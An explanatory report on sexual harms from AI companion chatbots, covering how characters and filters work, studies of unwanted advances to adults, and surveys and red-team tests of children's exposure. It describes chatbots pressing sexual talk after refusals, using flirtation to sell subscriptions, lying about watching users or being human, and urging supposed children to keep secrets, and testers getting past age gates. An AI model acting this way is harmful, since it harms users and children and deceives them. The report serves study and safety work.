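# Sexual harm from AI companion chatbots and how developers limit it

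## What are companion chatbots, and what sexual harms are feared?

A companion chatbot is a program that a company designs or markets to converse like a friend, lover, confidant or fictional character. People use these chatbots for friendship, romance, emotional support and role-play, in which the user and the chatbot write a story together by speaking as characters. Replika gives each user a single companion, while on Character.AI users write the characters. Character.AI, whose sale in bankruptcy awaits court approval, has 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Many people also look for company in general assistants, which are chatbots made for many tasks, such as ChatGPT.

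Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes a 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. Eight percent had used a companion chatbot, and 79 percent had used either a companion or an assistant.

People fear several kinds of sexual harm from companion chatbots. A chatbot may press sexual talk on an adult who does not want it, or hold a sexual conversation with a child. Users may build sexual chatbots that imitate people they know. Critics also worry that someone who acts out abuse with a chatbot may come to take real abuse less seriously. Researchers have measured some of these harms and plaintiffs have alleged some in court, but for others there is little data either way.

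### How the software produces a character

A companion chatbot is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The operator gives it a personality by placing standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's messages. The system prompt includes the character description, and might tell the model to write as a sarcastic ship's captain, keep replies short and avoid explicit sex.

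The model keeps nothing from one message to the next, so the service's software rebuilds the whole input each time the user sends a message. *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, the Chinese version of an engineering post by Groeneveld for Character.AI, lists what the input contains: the character, the type of chat, attributes of the user, the persona the user has adopted, pinned memories and the history of the conversation. When a companion seems to remember a birthday or a sexual preference, the software has stored a line of text and added it back to the input. Earlier sexual messages in a chat also become part of the input for later replies.

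That input has limited space. JanitorAI's *The Basics*, a guide for people who write characters on another platform, recommends fewer than 2,500 "permanent tokens" per character (a token is a word or part of one). Personality, scenario, chat memory and the user's persona all share this space, and an overlong character can make the model lose track of the conversation sooner. Images, video and voice usually come from additional models connected to the chat, each of which needs its own safety checks.

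Conversations also shape the models over time. Chai, Character.AI and Nomi told eSafety that they used chat histories to fine-tune their models, which means training them further on selected examples. All three said they screened the chat histories for at least some kinds of harmful content. Character.AI's guide for creators, *character book*, lists four influences on a reply: the character's attributes, the user's persona, the current conversation, and user feedback such as star ratings. It also warns that if a user changes the subject, a character "may try to be cooperative and follow their lead".

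That pliancy matters for sexual safety. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British study of chatbots and violence against women and girls, traces it to training on human approval, which rewards agreement. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and affirm users even when they are wrong or the content is harmful. This looks like a defect in a general assistant, but the study points out that in a companion it is hard to tell apart from the product working as intended.

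### How a user builds and publishes a character

A user-built character is a persona that a user writes and that runs on a platform's language model. The user starts with a name and a picture. JanitorAI bars explicit pictures here and requires a tag marking the character as "Limited" or "Limitless". The biography on the character's page is only for human readers. The user then fills in what the model receives, which is a personality field (traits, appearance, backstory and sample dialogue), an optional scenario, and an opening message. Most models copy the opening message's style in their replies.

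Creating a character on Character.AI takes less work. The site's quick mode takes under a minute, and most creators seem to add little more. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) examined 2.1 million English-language greetings, the opening messages that introduce a character, from pages collected between July 2024 and January 2025. Creators could also add a long description of up to 500 characters and a free-form definition of up to 32,000, but only 33 percent of the bots had the description and 4 percent had the definition. These figures exclude any text that creators had hidden, because the crawler read only web pages. Even so, the typical character on the site looks like a name and an opening scene, with the company's model supplying the rest. This weakens the defence that a badly behaved character is simply its creator's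 work.

The author then chooses an audience. Techopedia, a technology reference site, says Character.AI bots can be public, private, or unlisted, which means that only people with the link can find them. Strangers can complain about a public character but not a private one, so automated checks are the main safeguard for private characters. Platforms also decide what their search pages and recommendations show. Chai told eSafety that when its software flags a character as inappropriate for children, it removes the character from the public discovery feed and the default search but doesn't delete it.

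During a chat, the platform can check what the user sends with an input filter and what the model produces with an output filter. Either filter may use a list of banned words or a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a piece of text or an image is to break a rule. Filters make both false positives, where they flag harmless content such as a survivor's description of an assault, and false negatives, where they miss harmful content.

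Platforms differ widely in how much they screen prompts and outputs. In answers covering July to September 2025, Character.AI told eSafety that it ran classifiers on both across all the models where the regulator expected them. Chub AI said it did not check outputs, and that it used a blocklist to check prompts for new child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) material on 56 percent of its models. CSEA material means images, video or, in some countries including Australia, text that sexualises a child or shows a child's abuse, including AI-generated material. eSafety published the companies' answers without testing them.

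Two other controls, red-teaming and age assurance, operate outside the chat. Red-teaming is deliberate testing of a system to find where its safeguards fail. All four companies that eSafety questioned said they did some, though Chub AI and Nomi left out some of their models. Age assurance is any method of checking, estimating or inferring a user's age. One type, age prediction, infers it from how someone uses an account. During those three months, the four companies relied on app-store ratings, users' self-declared ages, or both.

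### Four kinds of service

A company's control over this chain depends on what it sells. On Character.AI, Chai and Chub AI, users write characters for other users to chat with, and the company runs the model, which it may not have made. During eSafety's reporting period, about a third of Character.AI's models were its own, while outside volunteers had altered and shared every model on Chub AI. A company that uses other people's models may not know what data went into its product, eSafety observes, but it can still filter the model's inputs and outputs.

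Single-companion apps, such as Replika and Nomi, have no such marketplace. The user picks a type of relationship or adjusts the companion's backstory, appearance and boundaries, then talks to it, often for months. Nomi told the regulator that users could not share their characters, and that it blocked certain words in descriptions to stop people from creating characters who appear to be minors. It had seven staff, none of them assigned full-time to safety. Because no stranger wrote the character, an unwelcome advance must result from the company's choices, the user's own settings or the chat so far.

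People also use general assistants as companions. Of the Australian children who had ever used a companion or an assistant, 54 percent had done so for what eSafety calls companion-type purposes, a broad category that includes advice about physical health (33 percent) and talk about feelings or challenges in life (22 percent). McGlynn and colleagues cite an MIT analysis of a million ChatGPT logs in which sexual role-play was the second most common use, at over 12 percent of queries. That figure comes from one collection of logs and may not hold for ChatGPT users in general, but it suggests that sexual role-play is not limited to companion apps.

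With the last kind of service, users can run the chatbot themselves, without a company operating it. They use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. The documentation for SillyTavern, a program for chatting with characters, describes a personality summary and a first message much like those on the platforms. It lists downloadable models such as LLaMA 2 alongside commercial ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor conversations and refuse requests, but a downloaded model is restrained only by what remains of its original training, which the user can also change.

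These categories overlap. McGlynn and colleagues describe the character card, a small portable file that holds a persona's personality, manner of speech and storytelling habits. Someone can write a card on one site and post it on a forum, where someone else can take it and run it with any model they like, so a platform that deletes a character does not delete the copies.

### Four roles for the chatbot, four kinds of victim

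*Invisible No More* provides the fullest typology of the feared harms, classifying them by the role the chatbot plays in the abuse.

| Type | The chatbot's part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-driven | Initiates the abuse | A companion sends a sexual message that the user did not invite |
| Chatbot-enabled | Helps a user commit abuse | An assistant advises a user on how to track a former partner |
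| Chatbot-simulated | Acts out abuse in role-play | A character takes part in a story about sexual violence |
| Chatbot-normalising | Excuses or endorses abuse | A companion agrees with an insult about women in general |

The types overlap, as the researchers who proposed them acknowledge. An unprompted notification from a companion app proposing a role-play may belong in both the first and third rows. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is harder to classify. Users asked it to alter photographs of women to show them in swimwear, and it sometimes returned nudity that nobody had requested. McGlynn and colleagues class the added nudity as chatbot-driven, even though users made the initial request.

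"Initiates" is an imprecise word because every chatbot reply follows from an input that software assembled. A sexual advance that surprises the user may come from the character's author, the company's training or an old message still in the chat history. McGlynn and colleagues say that "driven" describes the act and does not absolve developers or users of responsibility.

The harms also differ between adults and children. Adult users can be the target of unwanted advances. According to the typology, many of the targets are likely to be men and boys, since they make up most of the users of companion chatbots. Sexual material that is lawful and welcome for an adult can harm a child, even if the child asks for it.

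Non-consensual sexual content means sexual images, text or role-play about an identifiable person who has not agreed to it. That person may never have opened the app, and settings and report buttons inside a private chat cannot help someone who does not know the chat exists. Enabled abuse, such as stalking advice, also mostly affects people in this position.

Harm to people at large is the hardest to establish. The claim is that chatbots that simulate or excuse abuse make it seem more ordinary, which harms women and girls who have no connection to the user. Lee and Joseph found that greetings on Character.AI often cast the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other characters in the scene, and they suggest that this can subtly reinforce gender roles. They measured the text but not its effect on readers.

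### A thin and contested record

Before building their typology, McGlynn and colleagues searched seven academic databases and the open web until the end of January 2026. Their initial search returned 2,345 studies. They found twelve relevant academic studies and four relevant reports from organisations. Two of the reports concerned Grok, one examined character chatbots and one was a 2023 UNESCO report. Of the academic studies, six dealt only with Replika, and only one dealt with Character.AI, which has millions of users. Nine of the twelve, including every Replika study, used data from 2023 or earlier, and only five had been peer reviewed.

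The team kept only 12 of 2,345 papers, but its search terms were wide enough to catch almost any paper that mentioned a chatbot and a harm, so most of the rejected papers had never been about this subject. The make-up of the 12 is a better reason for caution than their small share. Companies have replaced their models several times since 2023, so a 2023 finding about Replika may be of little use for judging Replika now, and of less use for judging a platform where strangers write the characters.

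McGlynn and colleagues interpret the gap as "epistemic invisibility", a failure to recognise violence against women as a harm. Only one of the twelve studies, Sarah Wyer and Sue Black's examination of ChatGPT's responses about rape, framed its topic as violence against women. But some of the other eleven did document sexual harassment by chatbots without using that term.

*Invisible No More* openly argues for a new criminal offence of dangerous deployment of a chatbot, and describes abuse as being "in the DNA" of some products. The research took five months and drew on public documents, 15 expert interviews and a workshop. The researchers did not interview victims, citing time and ethics. The haste shows in at least one inconsistency, where the summary attributes a list of abuse-themed tags to Character.AI and a later chapter attributes it to Chub AI.

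They count fictional role-play as a form of violence, which is their most disputable step. They avoid the label "roleplay" because "play" suggests harmless fun, and prefer "simulated". They treat it differently from a violent novel because the chatbot responds, adapts to the user and helps write the abuse. They see a risk that this could blur fantasy and daily life and let the user rehearse it.

Lee and Joseph, who were not replying to them, interpret the same activity differently, treating Character.AI as partly a place for fan fiction. They link roughly a quarter of its characters to known fictional or real-world fandoms, and see bot-making there as "often with the aim of play rather than ill intent". Chai, which has a commercial interest in the question, told eSafety that its service is for "fiction storytelling". Part of the disagreement is factual, since evidence on what users go on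 to do could support or undermine the rehearsal argument. The rest is about whether acting out abuse with a machine is wrong in itself. Two people could accept every figure in the literature and still disagree about that, and so about how much of the recorded behaviour counts as violence.

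## Do chatbots make unwanted sexual advances to adults?

Some companion chatbots make uninvited and unwanted sexual advances, and some continue after the user says no. Most of the evidence concerns Replika. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) analysed 800 app-store reviews that complained of such behaviour, and smaller studies have since collected similar accounts from users of Character.AI, Nomi and other services. It is unknown how common such advances are among ordinary users.

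### What Replika's reviewers described

The researchers, at Drexel University in Philadelphia, gathered 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika, written between September 2017 and October 2023, from the US version of Google's app store. They dropped the very short and very long ones and used software to select those with a negative tone, which left 35,105. Two people read a sample of 500, looking for complaints of online sexual harassment, which the team defined as unwanted sexual behaviour on a digital platform that makes someone feel "offended, humiliated or intimidated". The two readers agreed almost every time. The team used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to search the full set, and it flagged 1,040 reviews. Human readers rejected 240 as mistakes, leaving 800.

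The figure of 800 is probably an undercount of the complaints in the store. The team checked the reviews that GPT-3.5 flagged but, apart from the trial sample, did not check the roughly 34,000 that it didn't flag. The length cap also removed the longest reviews, which had the most room for detail, and the tone filter may have removed reviews from people who liked the app but mentioned an advance in passing.

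| Complaint about the chatbot | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour, with too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |
| Carried on after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Sent or requested unwanted photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Used flirtation to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Ignored the app's own safety controls | 85 | 10.6% |
| Turned sexual very early on | 79 | 9.9% |
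| Made role-play uncomfortable | 23 | 2.9% |

Some reviews appear in more than one row. People wrote that the chatbot kept going after they typed "no" or "stop", or mentioned a partner. Others had tried the controls. Replika let users downvote a reply and choose a relationship such as friend, mentor or sibling, and one reviewer had picked "brother" to prevent flirting, without success. Some who had paid for the romantic setting also complained that the chatbot was more sexual or aggressive than they wanted.

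The complaints about photos and money often overlap. Several reviewers received a blurred sexual picture they had not asked for, followed by an offer to subscribe. For one reviewer, it arrived after only six messages. In other cases the chatbot pressed the user for a photo.

Reviewers most often expressed discomfort, disgust and disappointment. In 39 reviews, people said they had wanted a friend or a therapist, and in 24 they said the sexual advances had spoiled the support they came for. A few reported panic attacks, sleepless nights or trauma. Some of the fear reviewers described came from a separate fault, in which the chatbot falsely claimed to be watching them through the phone's camera. The researchers had no record of reviewers' ages, so they could not separate adults from children, although 21 reviewers said they were minors.

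Complaints like these can establish that chatbots make unwanted advances and what form the advances take. Hundreds of people described the same few patterns over six years, and misunderstanding or invention are unlikely to explain that. But the reviews cannot show how often it happens, because angry customers are more likely to write reviews than contented ones, and many people leave an app without writing one. Drexel University's own press release, *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, states that 22 percent of users experienced a persistent disregard for their boundaries, but the figure is actually 22 percent of 800 reviews that the team selected because they complained of harassment. Those 800 are about half of one percent of all the reviews collected, which is not a rate among users either.

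Screenshots are more direct evidence because they preserve what the chatbot wrote. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 people had posted to a Replika forum on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. They classed 1,678 excerpts, just under 5 percent, as sexual misconduct. Some show the user refusing and the chatbot then making another advance. But the category covers more than unwanted advances, including sexual chats with underage users. GPT-4o did most of the sorting and matched the human coders only moderately well. People post the moments they find striking, so this percentage, too, is a poor measure of frequency.

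### The same complaint on other services

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI companions, six of which had ended. One woman said her current companion, on the app Maoxiang, turned every topic sexual. When she objected, it replied that the relationship had reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature. Another, who had left her Character.AI companion, said it began making suggestive remarks during a scene about making dinner. When she told it to stop, it apologised and then started again. A third participant had chosen his app because it could produce explicit images.

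Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 adults in November 2025 for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, recruiting them from online communities for people who use AI companions. The most pervasive harm the interviewees had already suffered was unprompted sexual, violent or otherwise distressing content. One had used a Nomi companion mainly to work through emotions until it began bringing up a sexual fetish. The user contacted support and tried remedies from Reddit, then deleted the companion after two or three weeks. Members of such communities have little reason to disparage the products, which makes their complaints more credible, but a sample of 20 volunteers can't show how common the problem is.

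The evidence on Character.AI is more mixed. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) read 2,078 posts from seven Reddit communities and found a small group of users who were annoyed or upset by sudden sexual or romantic turns. One had complimented a character once and received a marriage proposal. Others encountered flirtation in stories about parents and children, and one posted a screenshot of coercive sexual behaviour with a warning for survivors of assault. Complaints that the characters were not sexual enough were "far more common", after the company had tightened its filters. Sexual turns may also stem from how a character was written, since 63 percent of the 1,468 popular character descriptions in the study set up an intimate relationship.

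### Why would a chatbot make an advance that nobody asked for?

Researchers have proposed four causes, and several could operate at once. All the evidence comes from people outside the companies who had no access to training data or internal tests.

The commercial explanation has the most evidence behind it, at least for Replika in 2022 and early 2023. Replika reserved sexual role-play for subscribers, and 93 reviewers described a chatbot that flirted and then asked for money. The timing also fits. According to an update log that users compiled, Replika's avatars began sending selfies around September 2022, with erotic ones at first only from female avatars, and complaints surged. Male avatars began sending erotic selfies in December, when complaints peaked at 2.97 percent of that month's reviews. (The paper's text dates the peak to December 2023, after its own data end, but its timeline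 points to 2022.) Complaints fell sharply once the company restricted erotic role-play in early 2023. The peak came just before the press covered the story, though news coverage may have prompted some people to write reviews. A blurred picture with a payment offer attached is also unlikely to be a language model's stray output, because someone had to build that feature. The reviews cannot show whether the company meant it to reach people who had chosen friendship.

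Sales cannot be the whole explanation, because complaints go back to Replika's launch in 2017. The models may also have learned the behaviour from sexual conversations. If friendly chats in the training examples often turned to flirtation and then sex, a friendly chat with a new user may go the same way. Razi, one of the Drexel researchers, thinks this is the likely cause, and blames companies for training on their users' chats without screening out harmful ones. Replika's chief executive wrote on Reddit that by August 2021 the app ran on its own version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which the company had tuned on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that most of Replika's users were young men, whose ratings might favour a style that other people dislike.

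Replika says it filters harmful material out of its training data, according to Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims*. The company did not reply to Live Science's request for comment. The training explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. A good test would compare one model's behaviour before and after a company tuned it on user chats, but outsiders cannot run that test.

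The third proposed cause is that the model stops acting on a refusal as the chat grows. A single "no" may drop out of the model's limited input, or may have little influence compared with pages of earlier flirtation. The Character.AI companion that apologised and then resumed its behaviour largely fits this explanation. But many Replika reviewers said the chatbot ignored their refusals straight away, when the refusals were presumably still in its input. Forgetting cannot explain those cases, which suggest that the model had never learned to treat "stop" as binding.

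Experiments on longer chats give this idea only indirect support. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models as companions while another model played the user and pressed them towards harmful behaviour. On average, the companions failed in 9.8 percent of one-turn conversations and 28.1 percent of seven-turn ones, but sexual misconduct was only one of the 13 kinds of harm counted. The rise also does not show that models get worse as a chat goes on, because longer chats contain more replies that can go wrong. If each turn carried an independent 9.8 percent risk, about half of the seven-turn chats would fail. At seven turns, GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 5 percent of chats and Qwen3-32B in 58 percent, which suggests that developers have a good deal of control over the outcome.

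Of the proposed causes of sexual advances specifically, tuning for engagement has the weakest evidence. On this account, companies adjust their models to favour replies that keep people talking, and sexual escalation is one such reply. Chen and Hiniker found companions that ended nearly every turn with a question, professed to need the user and hurried the relationship along. They call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. One participant said that quarrels with her companion used up her free messages and led to a paywall. These findings are consistent with tuning for engagement, but the researchers inferred the design from conversations and had no evidence of what the companies had optimised. Unwanted advances also drive some customers away, as the Replika reviews show, though a company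 might still benefit overall if more users enjoyed the advances than left because of them.

Some developers reportedly blame the user. One person Eom and colleagues interviewed said that when users complained on company forums, a lead developer told them they must have said something that the AI picked up on. That will sometimes be true, since earlier messages shape later replies, but it doesn't excuse advances that continue after a user has explicitly told the chatbot to stop.

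### Is "harassment" the right word?

Namvarpour and colleagues coined the term "AI-induced sexual harassment" for unwanted sexual behaviour by an AI system that creates a hostile environment, violates the user's boundaries or causes distress. They borrow three subtypes from research on human harassment: demeaning talk about gender, unwanted sexual attention, and coercion, of which the paywall is an example. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, also applies the term to chatbots that continue after the user explicitly refuses.

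The Drexel researchers define harassment by its effect on the person who receives it. They accept that a chatbot has no intent and no grasp of consent, although their own review of earlier work describes online harassment as intentional behaviour. Reviewers reported the same disgust, anger and fear that victims of human harassers report, and at least one used the word "harassment" unprompted. A chatbot can also cause this distress to thousands of people at once. On this view, requiring proof of intent would leave real distress unrecognised as harassment and let companies avoid responsibility because the chatbot meant no harm.

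The argument from effects has weak points. The team chose its 800 reviews by searching for harassment, so those reviews were likely to resemble it. Short reviews are also poor evidence of how severe or lasting the distress was. The paper's comparison of a user's reliance on the app to an employee's dependence on a boss is weak for most people, who can delete an app far more easily than they can leave a job. Some users, though, told interviewers that they had become too attached to leave.

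The alternative is to call the behaviour a product defect, which puts the responsibility on the manufacturer and avoids any question about the machine's mind. The Drexel researchers also make this case, arguing that the European Union's revised product liability rules, which cover AI systems and medically recognised psychological harm, could make Replika's maker liable. But "defect" has its own drawback, because it suggests that something broke. Razi says the behaviour "isn't an anomaly or a malfunction", and a chatbot that flirts to sell subscriptions may be working as its maker planned.

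The word "harassment" fits the sales prompts best. If a company sends sexual pictures to people who asked for a friend, hoping they will pay to see more, people at the company intend the advance. An advance caused by badly chosen training data or a lost refusal involves no such intent, so "defect" is more accurate, though the person receiving it may be unable to tell the difference.

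## How often do children meet sexual content in chatbots?

Among Australian teenagers who have used a chatbot, 7 percent say one has sent them nude or sexual pictures or chatted with them about kissing or sex. This is the most direct measurement so far, and it comes from eSafety's 2026 survey of children, which Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) reported in full in *Talking to machines*.

The 7 percent combines three experiences. Four percent of users aged 13 to 17 had chatted with a chatbot about kissing or sex, 4 percent had received a nude image and 3 percent had received a sexual image or video. Some reported more than one of these. Excluding images that were nude but not sexual, the total falls to 5 percent. Among all users aged 10 to 17, 4 percent said a chatbot had shared a nude image or video. eSafety asked only teenagers about sexual chat and sexual images, so there are no such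 figures for 10- to 12-year-olds, 6 percent of whom had used a companion.

Although 7 percent is a small share of teenage users, it would be roughly 90,000 people across the whole country.

### Why this is not the rate for companion chatbots

The exposure figures cover children who had used any chatbot, and most of them had used ChatGPT. In the sample, 78 percent had used an assistant and a small minority had used a companion. A teenager who asks ChatGPT for help with algebra counts as much toward the 7 percent figure as one who spends every evening with a romantic character.

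The published numbers are not enough to work out the rate among companion users. About 73 teenagers in the sample reported nude or sexual content, and about 120 had used a companion, so the rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the reports came from companion users, to around 60 percent, if all of them did. Nearly every child who had used a companion had also used an assistant, so even a separate figure for companion users would not show which product produced the material unless eSafety had asked about each app.

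One finding suggests the rate may be higher on companions. Twenty-one percent of teenage companion users had used one to flirt, date or be romantic, compared with 5 percent of teenage assistant users. But the companion figure is based on 47 teenagers, and Herbert and colleagues call it indicative only.

They also don't know whether the teenagers asked for the material. Some children use chatbots to explore their sexuality, which the researchers describe as a normal part of growing up. The question is also broad. Chat "about kissing or sex" could include a 14-year-old's question about a first kiss as well as an explicit role-play. Because eSafety asked whether these things had ever happened, a single remark counts the same as months of sexual conversation.

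### How many children keep quiet?

Other features of the survey probably make its figures too low. A panel company recruited the children through their parents, and children who hide their chatbot use from a parent may also hide it in the survey. Only 43 percent of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85 percent for assistants. Fewer than half of companion users said they had used one for any personal purpose, which is surprising because companions are marketed as friends. Herbert and colleagues suggest that some children were reluctant to say, or that the survey missed some of the ways they use companions.

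American surveys also suggest that such figures may be too low. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from a nonprofit that reviews media for families, covers 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Of those who had seen something from a chatbot that they felt was wrong for their age, 33 percent had told a trusted adult and 53 percent had not. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), a survey of 1,003 American children by a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, warns that stigma may lower its estimates. Children who suffer severe harm online, or who live in restrictive homes, may also be less likely to take part. Neither survey shows how much to adjust the Australian figures.

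Complaints to companies don't give a better count. Character.AI told eSafety that it had confirmed 3,164 user reports worldwide about pornography between July and September 2025. But 52 percent of the Australian children who used chatbots were unsure whether their apps had a way to report content, and another 16 percent said none did.

### What surveys in the United States add

The American surveys used different questions, so their percentages are easy to misread. A third survey, Common Sense Media's *Pornography and Sexual Content* (2026), covered 1,314 teenagers in the autumn of 2025. Forty-four percent had seen sexual images or video that they believed were AI-generated. Of those, 16 percent, or about 7 percent of all the teenagers, had seen some on a chatbot platform.

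| Survey | Group | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues, Australia | Chatbot users aged 13 to 17 | Nude or sexual images, or chat about kissing or sex | 7% |
| Thorn, US | Chatbot users aged 9 to 17 | Using a chatbot for flirty, romantic or sexual conversations | 11% |
| Common Sense Media, US, March 2026 | Chatbot users aged 9 to 17 | Anything they felt "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age | 17% |
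| Common Sense Media, US, autumn 2025 | All teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Apparently AI-generated sexual images on a chatbot platform | 7% |

Thorn's 11 percent includes innocent flirtation and conversations that children started themselves. The 17 percent covers any subject, including violence. Allowing for these differences, the American results are compatible with the Australian one. They suggest that a minority of young chatbot users, perhaps one in ten or fewer, would report sexual content if asked.

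The two countries seem to differ much more in how many teenagers use companions at all. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* gives 72 percent for the United States in 2025, while the Australian figure for teenagers is 10 percent. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Jacqueline Nesi, a researcher on teenagers and technology, suggests in Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* that some American teenagers may have counted any chatbot, despite the survey's definition. eSafety's researchers instead asked children which apps they had used, then did the sorting themselves. In the American survey, about a third of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, but that figure does not isolate sexual remarks either.

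For most teenagers, chatbots are still a minor source of sexual material. Seventy-four percent of the American teenagers surveyed had seen online pornography. Among those who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 82 percent had encountered it on social media, 41 percent on pornography sites and 16 percent in chatbots. A chatbot may still have more effect on a child who uses it heavily, because it responds to what the child says.

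### Adults posing as children

Researchers have also tested chatbots by posing as young users. Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, which studies technology and mental health, assessed Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions in the spring of 2025. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), testers could "easily elicit" sexual exchanges and had little trouble getting past age gates and the teenage safeguards on Character.AI. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* adds that some companions repeatedly hesitated over role-play that sexualised children, but went along after very little prodding. Darja Djordjevic of Stanford was surprised at how quickly conversations became explicit, according to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025).

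*Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), by the American campaign group ParentsTogether Action, describes a later test that quantified the problem, carried out with another American campaign group, the Heat Initiative. Adult researchers opened five Character.AI accounts for invented children aged 12 to 15. The 12-year-old's account listed her age as 13, the site's minimum, but in her role the researchers told each character she was 12. They chose ten characters to suit each child's interests, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions.

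The researchers first talked with each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes, stating the child's age in the first five. They then dropped the characters that gave flat or repetitive answers and talked longer with the 26 that offered ideas and seemed curious. In about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful replies. They classed 296 of these, or 44 percent, as grooming or sexual exploitation, which is about one such reply every ten minutes.

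The 44 percent is a share of the harmful replies, not of everything the characters wrote. The researchers also counted every harmful reply separately, so one long romantic conversation could add dozens to the total. Their category runs from simulated sex acts to flirting, excessive praise, offers of gifts and cuddling, so the 296 replies in it are not all explicit. The breadth makes some sense because grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust and secrecy in order to abuse them, often proceeds by steps that look harmless one at a time. Several characters with adult personas told the supposed child to hide the relationship from their parents.

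The method also made harmful exchanges more likely. The researchers picked characters likely to appeal to a particular child, including one labelled as the user's boyfriend, and spent most of their effort on the liveliest. In some conversations they raised sensitive topics themselves, and in others the character did. Both testing groups wanted the companies to keep under-18s off these services, and Common Sense Media was backing bills to regulate them. This is a reason to be careful with the headline totals, but not to doubt the transcripts, which ParentsTogether Action published.

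Tests like these show that a product can send sexual replies, but not how often real children receive them. A fair estimate would need a random sample of conversations from children's accounts, whereas the testers invented five children and steered their conversations. Most children in the surveys were not spending an hour at a time with a romantic character, so the test's rate of one sexual reply every ten minutes can be consistent with the 7 percent in Australia.

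Evidence that a chatbot can have sexual conversations with children still matters for judging a company's safeguards. Character.AI's characters continued such a conversation even though the account and the chat both gave the child's age. A service with millions of users can also produce many harmful conversations even if they are only a tiny share of the total. At least one company, Meta, had internal rules that permitted its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, as Iyer (2025) recounts in *New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'*.

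Records of real conversations would help to supply some of the evidence that surveys and tests lack. In a study of well-being that Iyer also describes, 244 Character.AI users donated 4,363 chat sessions, which shows that researchers can get such records without the company's help. Children's sexual conversations would be much harder to collect ethically, and volunteers might leave out the worst ones. The companies could draw a representative sample from their own logs.

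Any such estimate would also need a date, because the rules and the services are changing. The Australian survey ended on 4 March 2026, five days before new codes required chatbot services to keep sexual material from children. Character.AI had already begun to change its service by then, and according to eSafety it removed chat for under-18s in Australia in early 2026. At least in Australia, children who give their real age should therefore no longer be able to use the product tested in 2025.

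### What does it do to them?

Some children clearly find these encounters unpleasant. A few of the Replika reviewers who complained of sexual advances said they were minors, and ParentsTogether Action cites a mother's complaint that Character.AI had exposed her 11-year-old to sexualised content for two years. These accounts are evidence of distress in particular cases, but they cannot show how common it is, how long it lasts or whether the chatbot caused other problems the child had at the time.

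Fourteen percent of the Australian users had at some point felt unsafe or uncomfortable while using a chatbot, but Herbert and colleagues did not link those feelings to sexual content. They list longer-term psychological and developmental effects among the topics for future research, and Common Sense Media also calls the long-term developmental impact unclear.

The most closely related large body of research is about pornography. Common Sense Media's 2026 report cites studies suggesting that frequent exposure may be related to distorted attitudes about sex, consent and gender roles, and to unrealistic expectations of intimacy and bodies. Pornography may not be the cause, since teenagers who already hold such attitudes may look for more of it, and a difficult home life could contribute to both. In the report's survey, 26 percent of teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual images agreed that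 this had changed their expectations in relationships. This finding is self-reported and concerns images rather than chatbots, and the teenagers' expectations could have changed in different directions.

Chatbots differ from pornography in ways that could make the harm greater or smaller. Unlike a video, a chatbot can use a child's name, flatter them and reply when they say they feel uneasy. eSafety argues that the intimacy and interactivity of companions can raise the risk, and that they can blur what most people consider acceptable. A child who takes part in a scene may learn from it differently from one who watches. But text about a kiss is much milder than most pornography, and a child can question a chatbot or change the subject. Thorn found that 26 percent of young chatbot users had looked for information or advice about puberty or sexual health, which may do some of them good. A study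 that counted every conversation about sex as exposure to pornography would overlook this possible benefit.

A long romance with an adult character more closely resembles grooming. The praise, the claim of a special bond and the demand for secrecy are much the same, and a lonely child may feel the attachment just as strongly. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who advised ParentsTogether Action, argues that a human-like chat partner could influence lonely teenagers as a peer would. She was discussing hateful remarks, but her argument also applies to what a character presents as normal in a relationship. One fear is that a child who has kept a chatbot romance secret will more readily agree when an adult asks for secrecy.

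A human groomer can meet and assault the child, or obtain pictures and use them for blackmail. The child may later have to live with knowing that someone they trusted chose to abuse them. A chatbot conversation on its own involves no such person, so findings about grooming victims can't be used to estimate its harm. The conversation may still be harmful, particularly if the child believes the character is real. In the ParentsTogether Action test, some characters insisted that they were human.

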